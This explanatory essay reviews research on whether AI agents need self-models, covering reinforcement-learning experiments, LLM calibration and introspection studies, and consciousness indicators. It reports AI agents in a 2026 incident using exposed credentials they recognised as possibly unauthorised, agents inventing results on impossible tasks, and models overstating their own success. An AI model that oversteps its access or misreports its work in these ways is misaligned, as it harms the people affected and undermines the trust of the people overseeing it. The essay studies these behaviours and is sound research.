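Phua tested 20 trained agents with the self-model intact, then again with its output replaced by zeros. Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 88.5 to 88.2 per cent. The probability that an agent would be more confident on a correct trial than on an incorrect one fell from 0.92 to 0.50, which is chance, because confidence then stayed at about 0.54 whatever the agent did.

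Phua had designed the agents so that the part choosing actions bypassed the self-model, so disabling the module could not have affected those choices. The confidence judgements had no other source of information, so they were bound to become useless. The results match what someone who thinks action needs no self-model would predict, but they show only that an agent can act well without this kind of self-model if engineers build it that way. They do not show what would happen to an agent that had learned to act through its self-model.

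Losing the confidence judgements could still lower an agent's score. An agent that always bets and is right 88.2 per cent of the time averages 0.76 points per bet offered, because it loses a point on the other 11.8 per cent. If it could decline every bet it was going to lose, it would average 0.88. A self-model that plays no part in choosing an answer can therefore still help an agent decide whether to rely on that answer.

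### Benefits that remain after training

A self-model might also improve an agent during training and then no longer be needed. There is a hint of this in another of Phua's experiments, which added random noise to the agents' workspace, an internal memory that other parts of the network read. Noise at 4 per cent of the signal's strength cut accuracy from 100 to 75 per cent in agents that had never had a self-model. Agents trained with a self-model stayed above 80 per cent even when the noise was half as strong as the signal, and they kept this tolerance when the self-model was switched off.

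Something other than the self-model's activity during performance therefore protected these agents. This fits the offline-training reply but supports it only weakly, because the agents with self-models also had a different architecture and an extra training objective. Phua attributes the tolerance to this whole family of agents rather than to the self-model.

In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024), Premakumar and colleagues trained networks on three classification tasks and also trained them to predict their own internal activity. The networks became simpler. Their weights, the strengths of their connections, had a narrower spread, and a mathematical measure of complexity fell. The effect grew when the researchers gave self-prediction more importance in training.

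The proposed explanation is that a simple network is easier to predict. Training can reduce self-prediction error by improving the prediction or making the network more predictable, and it apparently did both. This resembles Hohwy and Michael's explanation of how self-narratives can be accurate.

This result does not show that self-prediction improves control. A classifier labels its input but does not act on a world that changes in response, and a simpler network does not necessarily perform better. Xie's add-on agents also learned to predict their own activity, but this did not improve their survival.

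### Modelling attention

To test Graziano's attention schema theory, several groups have built artificial agents with a model of their own attention. Wilterson and Graziano described an early example in 2021. Phua comments that such studies typically reported performance gains without systematically removing components to find out which were necessary.

In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke and Doerig (2024) gave an agent spare capacity and let training determine its use, rather than installing a schema. The agent had to track and catch a ball in a noisy environment. The less certain it was about where its attention was directed, the more it benefited from the spare capacity, which developed into an attention schema. The result suggests that, for a self-model to be worth having, the state it represents must matter for the task and be hard to track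 otherwise. Xie's agents did not meet this condition because they could observe their own position and energy.

Later research has concentrated on agents that interact. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) compared several ways of adding an attention schema to agents that learn together. In their preliminary results, agents performed best when they used the schema as a recurrent internal control, so that its earlier states influenced its later ones.

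Farrell and Ziman (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that agents with an attention schema were better at classifying what other agents were attending to, and that their own attention was easier for others to classify. Pairs of these agents also did better at a task in which each had to predict the other to paint a scene together. The researchers found that the improvements were limited to tasks about the attention of other agents and were not explained by greater network complexity.

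An agent's schema can therefore help its partner as well as itself, just as a doubles player who is easy to read helps her teammate. Experiments that test agents alone, as Xie's did, would miss this benefit. But these results are evidence only that a schema helps in predicting others, not that it helps an agent control itself.

### Planning with a model of one's own choices

When an agent plans several steps ahead, it has to simulate what it would do in each future situation. If there are only a few possible actions, it can try them at random. With a large or continuous range of actions, it needs a way to pick out plausible ones. Yoo, de la Torre and Yang (2023), in *Dual policy as self-model for planning*, call the source of these candidate actions a self-model.

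Yoo and colleagues compared three agents that had to reach a goal while avoiding a predator. One acted from its policy without planning. The other two also had a world model and used it to plan part of the time. One of them took its candidate actions from its ordinary policy, and the other took them from a "distilled" policy, a separate network trained to predict the agent's own past actions. In some tests, they added a reflex that overrode the policy whenever the predator came too close. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the agent reached the goal.

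| Test | No planning | Planning with the ordinary policy | Planning with the distilled policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small map | 62 | 86 | 88 |
| Medium map | 28 | 56 | 87 |
| Large map | 8 | 18 | 49 |
| Reflex to freeze | 42 | 72 | 81 |
| Reflex to flee | 98 | 98 | 93 |

The reflexes are the best test of self-knowledge. An agent that plans with its ordinary policy will predict that it will run from a nearby predator, when it will actually freeze. A network trained on the agent's actual behaviour, called the distilled policy, can learn about the reflex and plan around it. The results for freezing fit this explanation, but with the fleeing reflex, the predator caught the agent in 6 per cent of attempts when it planned with the distilled policy, compared with 2 per cent when it planned with its ordinary policy. Yoo and colleagues had expected the distilled policy to help only when the reflex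 was harmful, but this does not explain why the agent performed worse with it when the reflex was useful.

They attribute the large gains on bigger maps to better exploration, which gives the agent more varied experience to learn from. If they are right, much of the benefit came from training on that experience rather than from predicting the agent's behaviour more accurately during planning.

The comparison also lacks a planner without a self-model. Yoo and colleagues count even an ordinary policy as a self-model when it is used to imagine future actions, and the agent that did not plan had no world model either. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of self-model in a single environment and does not show whether a planner could do without one.

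A similar gap affects *MARTI-5* (Pivovarov and Shumsky, 2025), which describes a game-playing agent that works out which part of its input represents itself. The agent examines how each promising feature of the input changes, and counts the feature as part of itself if knowing the agent's last action makes the feature's next value, on average, at least twice as predictable. In the video game Pong, the agent uses this test to identify its own paddle and reject its opponent's.

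Pivovarov and Shumsky conclude that their agent gains an advantage by separating itself from the world. It lost at Pong by an average of 11.5 points, compared with 15.8 for their previous model, but they did not test it with its self-model disabled. They also list a standard deep-learning agent, with no designed self-model, that won by an average of 20 points. The systems learn in such different ways that neither comparison isolates the self-model's contribution.

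### Learning from experiments on oneself

Tomaszewski (2026) separated having a self-model from using it. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, a system disables parts of its own network, records how much its output changes, and learns to predict the effects of changes it has not yet tried. He calls this self-interventional learning.

The main experiments used an artificial network with 24 components. The system disabled each component separately, then some pairs. As the number of pairs it had tried rose from 4 to 56, its average error in predicting the effects of disabling untried pairs fell from 0.034 to 0.015. In another experiment, Tomaszewski shuffled the records so that each pair was matched with another pair's effect. The error rose from 0.014 to 0.074, which shows that accurate predictions depended on facts about particular components and not just on the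 typical size of an effect.

The system then had to choose which of six pairs it could switch off with the least damage, and it did this for nine sets of pairs. Tomaszewski scored each choice by its regret, scaled so that 0 is the best available choice and 1 the worst.

| How the system chose | Average regret |
|---|---|
| At random, ignoring its self-model | 0.38 |
| By the predictions of the same self-model | 0.26 |
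| By adding the remembered effects of disabling each component alone | 0.29 |

The first two rows differ only in whether the system used its self-model, so they are good evidence that using one can improve decisions. But the learned self-model was not significantly better than simple addition (p = 0.24).

The reason is how the components interact. Two components may back each other up, so that losing either does little harm but losing both is serious. Adding the effects of the separate losses misses this. On choices designed to involve such backups, addition had an average regret of 0.33, compared with 0.01 for the learned model. On ordinary choices, where the effects of two losses do roughly add up, addition had a regret of 0.006 and the learned model 0.21. Both did badly when the choices involved components that worked only in combination.

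Simple addition also counts as self-modelling in the broad sense, because it uses remembered facts about the system's own components. The experiment therefore compares an elaborate self-model with a basic one. The choices were also about the system's own structure, so information about that structure was unusually valuable.

Tomaszewski found less benefit when he applied the method to repairing networks that recognise images. On pictures of clothing, choosing repairs by learned predictions gave 0.55 percentage points more accuracy after damage than choosing among repairs the system had tried. With different images and another type of network, the gain was 0.03 points over 82 runs, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.31 to 0.37. The learned predictions still carried information about which repairs would work, but no longer gave better results than direct trials.

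### Detecting a self-model that nobody designed

So far, "without a self-model" has mostly meant without a module that an engineer designed. An agent might still form a self-model during training. For instance, Xie's agents without modules could have learned to represent something about their own future behaviour. If so, the comparison understates how much they relied on such information.

The clearest evidence for this possibility comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable, and the player has to think ahead. Some agents learn to play it well by trial and error, although their designers gave them no world model or planning procedure. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* notes that the best of them rival MuZero, a system that plans with a learned world model. Bush and colleagues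 examined one of these agents in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and concluded that it plans internally.

A common way to look for such a plan is to use a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity. It works in four steps:

1. The researcher records the activity while the agent plays many puzzles.
2. The researcher labels each recording with something the agent did later, such as the direction in which it pushed a particular box.
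3. The probe learns to predict the label from the activity.
4. The researcher tests the probe on puzzles it has not seen.

If the probe predicts well, the network's activity contains information about what the agent will do, but the agent may not have a plan. The activity also encodes the positions of the boxes, and the probe might be computing the likely next push from those positions. Researchers can reduce this risk by keeping the probe simple and checking that it predicts better from the network's activity than from a description of the board.

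An agent can contain information that has no effect on its behaviour. The temporal self-model in Xie's agents correctly learned that the slow level of the network was easier to predict than the fast one. A researcher could have read this from the module's output, but in the add-on design the agents' decisions did not depend on it.

To find out whether an agent uses the information, researchers have to change that information and observe what the agent does. Suppose a probe finds activity corresponding to "push this box up", and the researcher alters it to correspond to "push this box left". If the agent then pushes the box left, the activity helps to control its moves. If the agent merely plays worse, the result is hard to interpret, because almost any disturbance might have that effect. Bush and colleagues report that the representations they found influenced the agent's behaviour as representations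 used for planning should.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) goes further by examining the mechanism in an agent of the same type. It traces the network's activity over time and analyses its kernels, the small filters it applies across the board, to explain how the network represents and extends a sequence of planned moves. In 2024, researchers also reported signs of look-ahead in chess networks that play without search, meaning without explicitly trying out continuations.

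A plan is information about an agent's own future actions. If the agent uses it to choose its moves, the plan is a self-model on the lenient definition, although nobody designed it. So an agent that performs well without a self-modelling module does not by itself refute the claim that self-models are necessary. But the Sokoban plan is a narrow self-model. It need not cover the agent's body or the limits of its abilities, which never change in the game, and there is no evidence that the network represents the planned moves as its own.

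It is harder to show that an agent has no self-model than to show that it has one. A simple probe may fail because the network stores the information in a form the probe cannot read. Disabling a component may have no effect because another component takes over, as with Tomaszewski's backups. A counterexample to the claim that adaptive control needs a self-model would have to be an adaptive agent in which several detection methods find no self-model, including interventions on more than one component at a time.

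### Designing a convincing test

A small change to Xie's world would make a better test. Its agents move at a speed of 1.0 and its predators chase them at 0.6. If an agent's speed sometimes fell to 0.5 without warning, the right decision would depend on the agent's own speed. At full speed it could snatch food near a predator and escape, but at half speed the same attempt would often be fatal. The test would have to hide the agent's velocity, which Xie's agents could see, so that the agent had to infer its speed from the results of its movements. The scoring would also have to penalise excessive caution, because an agent that always avoided predators would not need to know its speed.

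An experimenter could compare an agent that has a module for estimating its own speed with two others of the same size. One would have no such module, and training would determine how it used the extra capacity. The other would have a module that supplied random numbers to the part of the network that chooses actions, a control that Xie says the original experiment lacked. If the agent with the speed estimate did better than both, extra capacity could not explain its advantage.

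To check that the agent used the estimate, the experimenter could replace the estimate with one recorded at half speed while the agent was moving at full speed. An agent that relied on the estimate should start to avoid predators it could easily outrun. If its behaviour did not change, any advantage must have come from something else, perhaps the module's effect on training.

The experimenter should also probe the network without the module. If it performed just as well, contained a readable estimate of its own speed, and became more cautious when the experimenter altered that estimate, engineers could skip designing a self-model for this task only because the agent had learned one.

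## Judging whether capable AI agents must model themselves to act well

Many AI agents consist of a large language model and a harness, the program that gives the model instructions, runs its commands and returns the results. A coding agent may read files, edit them and run tests for many minutes before it submits its work. Developers set the model's weights during training and mostly leave them unchanged afterwards. If the offline-training reply is right, such an agent should need no self-model while it works.

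Three questions about these agents are separate: whether they have self-models, whether their good performance depends on those models, and whether an agent of another design could perform well without one. An agent might hold accurate information about itself and ignore it, as Xie's small agents ignored their add-on modules. It might also act well using information about itself that an outside program supplies.

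### Fixed weights and changing behaviour

An agent with fixed weights can still change its behaviour. In their position paper *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) distinguish learning that alters the weights from learning that alters the agent's instructions, tools or stored memories. Within a single task, the agent also has a context, a working memory of what it has read and written. If a test fails, the error message enters the context, and the same weights produce a different next step. Written reasoning has a similar effect, because each line the model writes becomes input for the next. The walking robot that adapted to a locked knee also combined a fixed policy with a memory of recent events.

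The context can hold information about the agent too. If an agent has failed three times to fix a bug, the record of those failures is evidence of what it can do, and it can use that record to decide whether to try again. On the lenient criterion, the record is a self-model, written in plain text rather than stored by training. Finding out whether agents use such records well requires experiments.

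### Predicting success

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate, before answering a question, the probability that they knew the answer. The models did this well, and the ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, though their estimates there were less accurate.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. The usual measure of this ability is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. Newer and larger models generally did not have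 a higher AUROC, although Claude models showed an improving trend.

For longer tasks, Barkan and colleagues asked for a new estimate after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

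*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found similar overconfidence on 100 harder coding tasks. A separate copy of the same model reviewed each finished solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate after the work | Actual success rate | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
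| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Estimates made before work began separated successes from failures slightly better, perhaps because a plausible-looking solution reassured the reviewer. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers asked for estimates partway through, confidence usually fell as the work went on, but about as much for successful attempts as for failed ones.

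GPT-5.2-Codex solved about a third of a difficult set of tasks, although its copies could barely tell its successes from its failures. An agent can evidently write working software without accurately predicting whether it will succeed. Such predictions matter more when someone has to decide whether to attempt the task.

### Whether better prediction improves decisions

Barkan and colleagues tested such decisions by offering models a series of nine contracts. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it solved the programming task and lost $1 if it failed. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve half of them, and accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average. A model with perfect foresight would accept only the half it could solve and average 50 cents per contract offered.

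With a probability of success *p*, the expected profit from accepting is 2*p* − 1 dollars, so a model maximises expected profit by accepting whenever *p* is above 0.5. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates and risk preferences, but the estimates were too high. A model that estimates its chance of success at 70 per cent when the true figure is 40 per cent will predict an average gain of 40 cents each time it accepts, but will lose 20 cents on average.

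The context included earlier contracts and their outcomes, so the models could learn from failure without any change to their weights. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and earned roughly nothing.

Sonnet 3.5 mainly became more cautious and did not get better at telling which tasks it could solve. Caution alone can be enough to improve a model's choices. Suppose a model gives an estimate of 0.9 for tasks it can solve and 0.7 for tasks it can't, and so accepts them all. If it learns to subtract 0.3 from every estimate, it will accept the first group and decline the second. The only new thing it would need to learn about itself is that it is too optimistic.

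Training can also improve the estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small language model to state its confidence, *c*, at every step of a task. The reward for each statement included the term

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²,

where *Y* is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. Honesty pays under this rule. If an attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, a stated confidence of 0.3 earns 0.79 on average and a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.43.

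Hathidara first trained and tested the model on recordings of its untrained version. The last column of the table gives the AUROC of a comparison predictor that used only the number of steps elapsed and the output length.

| Environment | Before training | After training | Step count and length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld (text games) | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
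| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

An observer with a step counter therefore did better than the trained model in two of the three environments. The training still helped, because the model's confidence predicted success better than chance even after Hathidara controlled for step count and length.

In a second experiment, the agent learned from its own live attempts at household tasks. The typical gap between its stated confidence and its actual success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Carrying out only high-confidence attempts gave a better success rate than before, and the training did not make the agent worse at the tasks. The agent had mainly learned which tasks were hard for it. From its first step, it could recognise which tasks it would probably fail, but it was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

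### Recognising a limit without acting on it

An agent can also recognise a problem and carry on anyway. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's investigation of a 2026 incident in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. One agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorised, but the activity continued.

Chen and colleagues made computer tasks impossible, for example by asking an agent to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 such tasks, but it also abandoned the task for the right reason, without inventing a result, in only 26. Noticing the obstacle required no self-model, because the obstacle was a fact about the task. To stop, however, the agent had to act on what it had noticed.

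The researchers then searched for a better harness without changing the model's weights. On the tasks used in the search, the share of correct responses rose from 45 to 94 per cent. A similar search on customer-service tasks raised it from 42 to 61 per cent, but the gain did not carry over to 32 new impossible tasks, where the agent got 8 right both before and after. The number of feasible tasks it solved also fell from 19 to 9 out of 32, so rewarding an agent only for stopping can make it give up too easily.

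In another test, the harness itself wrote the notice abandoning the task, and correctly did so for 53 of the 64 impossible tasks. Chen and colleagues wanted to measure the agent, so they gave it no credit for these. A user who only wants impossible work to stop might not care which part of the system stopped it, as long as the harness let feasible work continue.

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) compared informing a model with constraining it. Sixteen models worked on tasks that included subjects in which they had scored badly. Wang counted how often they answered wrongly in a weak subject after going ahead without help.

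| Condition | Share of weak-subject tasks failed without asking for help |
|---|---|
| No information | 0.600 |
| Model told its own scores | 0.605 |
| Model told its scores and instructed to act on them | 0.514 |
| Outside program decides by the scores | 0.143 |

Telling the models about their weaknesses made no difference unless an instruction came with it. The outside program did much better, but partly because the measure cannot count a task handed to someone else as a failure. On a fairer measure that includes the helper's mistakes, the whole system succeeded on 47.5 per cent of tasks, up from 37.3 per cent, with a helper that was right only half the time. Wang's numbers also need some care, since the text gives 0.937 as the highest failure rate without information, but the table of results lists a model at 1.000.

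### Describing one's own dispositions

A model that predicts failure on a hard task may only have judged the task to be hard, as any competent observer could. A model gives better evidence of self-knowledge if it predicts its own behaviour more accurately than another model with the same information. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues tested this by training one model to predict how it would behave in hypothetical situations and a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. According to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the first model predicted itself more accurately, which suggests that it had access to something the records did not contain.

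The advantage was narrow. Models failed to predict properties of their longer responses, and they had no advantage in predicting when hints or follow-up questions would sway them. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict itself by simulating its answer internally, which would work only for short answers. Such a model would not need a stored description of itself, much as a player can learn how she would hit a ball by imagining the stroke.

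Other tests have been less favourable. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes work by Song and colleagues in which a model's judgements about grammar matched its own internal probabilities no better than another model's judgements did. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), even the most capable models tested struggled to predict whether they would refuse a request or find a question difficult. When asked for questions they could not answer, nearly all of them wrote factual questions they could clearly answer.

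Researchers have also given models new dispositions and asked the models about them. Betley and colleagues trained models to have particular behavioural traits, tested whether they could describe those traits, and concluded in *Tell me about yourself: LLMs are aware of their learned behaviors* (2025) that models are aware of behaviours they have learned. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the features of a classification problem. According to Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel's *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), the models then reported those weights accurately, even with strong controls against guessing from the input. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may be recalling facts about themselves stored during training rather than observing their own decisions. Such stored knowledge still counts as a self-model on the lenient criterion. It would resemble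 a tennis player's knowledge that she favours her forehand, which she can state without watching herself play.

### Detecting one's own internal states

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can report what is happening inside them at the moment. The method, called concept injection, works in four steps:

1. The researcher records a model's internal activity in response to a word such as "dust" and subtracts its average activity for other words. The difference represents the concept.
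2. A prompt tells the model that researchers may inject thoughts into its activity, and asks whether it detects one.
3. While the model answers, the researcher adds the pattern for "dust" to its activity.
4. The trial counts as a success if the model coherently reports an injected thought before mentioning the word, and identifies the concept correctly.

At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials, and it never reported an injection in the 100 trials without one. The injections did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions. Lindsey stresses that the model usually failed and that the mechanism could be shallow and specialised.

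Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to ordinary control. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's answer as if the model had written it. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. If the concept of bread had also been injected into its earlier activity, the model accepted the word as intended. It seems to have used its earlier state to judge whether an output was its own, similar to how people distinguish their own errors from those with outside causes.

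Singh and colleagues argue that such experiments do not yet establish introspection. In Lindsey's main test, something unusual happens only on the trials where the model's activity is altered, so the test cannot distinguish a model that detects the alteration from one that detects only that something is unusual. They therefore added a condition in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but its activity was left alone. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern in the original test, but in this condition they often reported that their activity had been altered. When asked to choose between an altered prompt, altered activity and neither, they could not reliably tell the first two apart, so they may have been detecting anomalies of any kind.

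The same researchers re-examined experiments in which a model learns to predict labels derived from its own internal activity. A simple classifier that saw only the input did as well as the model. When they made the labels unrelated to the input's meaning, the model's accuracy dropped almost to what it would get by always guessing the most common label.

This criticism is limited because Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, and they conclude only that the evidence for introspection is insufficient. Other replications are mixed. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that open models can also detect injections, but at many of the network layers tested, injection made the models just as likely to agree that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow as to report an injection in themselves. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that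 models can deny an injection even when the probabilities they assign to possible answers show signs of it. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has no information about the injection, just as a person's failure to report an error is weak evidence that they did not register it.

Training can make models far more reliable at detecting changes to their activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Rivera and Africa in which light additional training raised accuracy to as much as 95.5 per cent with no false alarms. But training may only install a detector for this one task. Singh and colleagues point out that a rule could do the same job by printing "my activations were altered" whenever activity exceeds a threshold, without monitoring anything as its own.

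Even perfect detection would answer only the first of the three questions. To show that an agent's work depends on introspection, researchers would have to disable the mechanism behind it and find that the agent then coded or planned worse. Lindsey did not identify that mechanism, so these experiments do not show whether the agent's work depends on it.

### Which tasks depend on facts about the agent

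The theorems imply that an agent needs a fact about itself only when that fact changes the right action, which gives a way to sort tasks.

| Task | Fact about the agent that matters | Another possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a familiar question | None | Not needed |
| Deciding when to ask for help | Its chance of being right | A record of its scores by subject |
| Budgeting a long task | How much it can do with the steps left | A harness that counts steps and compares past tasks |
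| Improving its own training | Its weaknesses, and which practice helps | A person or program that sets exercises |

A model asked for the capital of France needs to know about France. If a wrong answer would do harm and help is available, it also matters whether the model is likely to be right. The same is true when a model chooses between using a tool and relying on its own knowledge. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested this choice and found that all the models were much worse at recognising what they could do without tools.

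The last column shows why needing information about an agent does not mean that the agent needs a self-model. Kaddour and colleagues found that asking GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs made its estimates less overconfident, reducing the average error from 0.42 to 0.30. An outside correction, fitted to the relation between its estimates and its results, reduced the error to 0.01. However, this correction does not help distinguish good work from bad. An agent that gave every task a 35 per cent chance of success would be almost exactly right on average, but its estimates would not help anyone choose which tasks to check. Information about a particular attempt has to come from the agent or from someone who inspects its work.

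### Whether self-improvement must come from within

Improving one's own training makes the greatest demands in the table. Liu and van der Schaar argue that agents need intrinsic metacognition to keep improving across many kinds of task. By this they mean that agents assess their own abilities, plan what and how to learn, and evaluate whether the learning worked. They compare this to an athlete who takes up a new sport, identifies her weaknesses, designs her own training and recognises when she needs a coach.

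Current agents mostly rely on learning procedures that people designed. Liu and van der Schaar expect a fixed procedure to fail in two ways. It may not suit a new field. For example, a method for learning to reason may be useless for learning fine movements. It may also stop working as the agent improves, such as when the agent's solutions become too advanced for its own checks to verify.

STaR, a method from 2022, has a model attempt problems and then trains it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The model improves without assessing its abilities or choosing its exercises. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, keeps a library of the skills it has learned and uses its record of progress to choose what to attempt next. It did better than versions whose goals were set externally, including one that followed an expert's curriculum. This supports choosing exercises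 to fit the agent's current abilities, but a curriculum that someone else kept up to date with those abilities might work as well.

The main reply to Liu and van der Schaar's argument is that the two failures come from fixed procedures, and an outside monitor need not be fixed. Another model could track the agent's results, identify its weaknesses and change its exercises, as a good coach does for a tennis player. Their definition of metacognitive learning allows either the agent or an outside mechanism to carry it out, and they favour dividing the work between agents and people. Their argument makes a strong case that something must hold current information about the learner, but it does not show that the learner itself must hold it.

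An outside monitor also has drawbacks. It must keep pace with the agent, and it may miss information that only the agent has. Binder and colleagues found such an advantage for short answers, but so far it looks small, and Hathidara's step counter shows how well a very simple observer can do. If the monitor is a permanent part of the system, the system as a whole arguably models itself, which again raises the problem of where the agent's boundary lies.

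### From capability to consciousness

Some theories tie consciousness to self-modelling, such as Cleeremans's, which defines consciousness as the brain's theory about itself. Even if such a theory is right, we cannot infer that an agent is probably conscious from its capability alone, because the evidence leaves in doubt whether a very capable agent must model itself.

Passing a difficult test is evidence that an agent has a self-model only if having one makes success more likely, and proof only if the test requires one. Suppose that a theory requires a particular kind of self-model for consciousness, and that an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an agent has it. The agent then passes a test that 90 per cent of agents with the self-model pass. If 90 per cent of those without it also pass, the probability stays at 50 per cent. If only 30 per cent of those without it pass,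 the probability rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75 per cent. If none of them could pass, it rises to 100 per cent. Even then, the theory may treat self-modelling as one of several conditions for consciousness.

The self-model must also be the kind that the theory in question requires. If a theory requires an agent to represent its states as its own, a record of failed attempts in the context is not enough, and the introspection experiments have not yet shown that agents meet this requirement.

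Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, treat capability and self-modelling separately. Their model has three layers. Experts estimate the probability that a system has each of 206 indicators, which are fairly specific properties. The indicators provide evidence for 20 broader features, and 13 stances on consciousness give those features different weights. The final estimate is an average across the stances, weighted by how plausible experts find each one.

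One indicator of self-modeling is whether a system maintains representations of itself that differ in structure or function from its representations of other things. Self-modeling covers predicting one's own behaviour, understanding one's limits and telling oneself from others. Intelligence is a separate feature with its own indicators, such as performance on visual puzzles that test abstract reasoning. A high puzzle score therefore directly supports consciousness only on stances that treat intelligence as relevant, and it cannot replace evidence of self-representation.

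Shiller and colleagues found that the evidence was, on balance, against consciousness in the language models of 2024, though not decisively. The evidence against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, was much stronger. They urge caution about the exact probabilities, and the result does not cover later models.

Suppose two coding agents fix the same bugs at the same rate. One estimates its own chance of success and asks for help when the estimate is low, while the other relies on a harness that consults a table of past scores. An experimenter could not tell from their success rates which agent is which, but could find out by altering the estimate and the table in turn and watching when each agent asks for help. Success rates are also not enough to determine whether the first agent represents the estimate as being about itself. That would require evidence about how the agent's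 internal states are organised. Determining whether either agent has any experience would require both that kind of evidence and a well-supported theory of consciousness.
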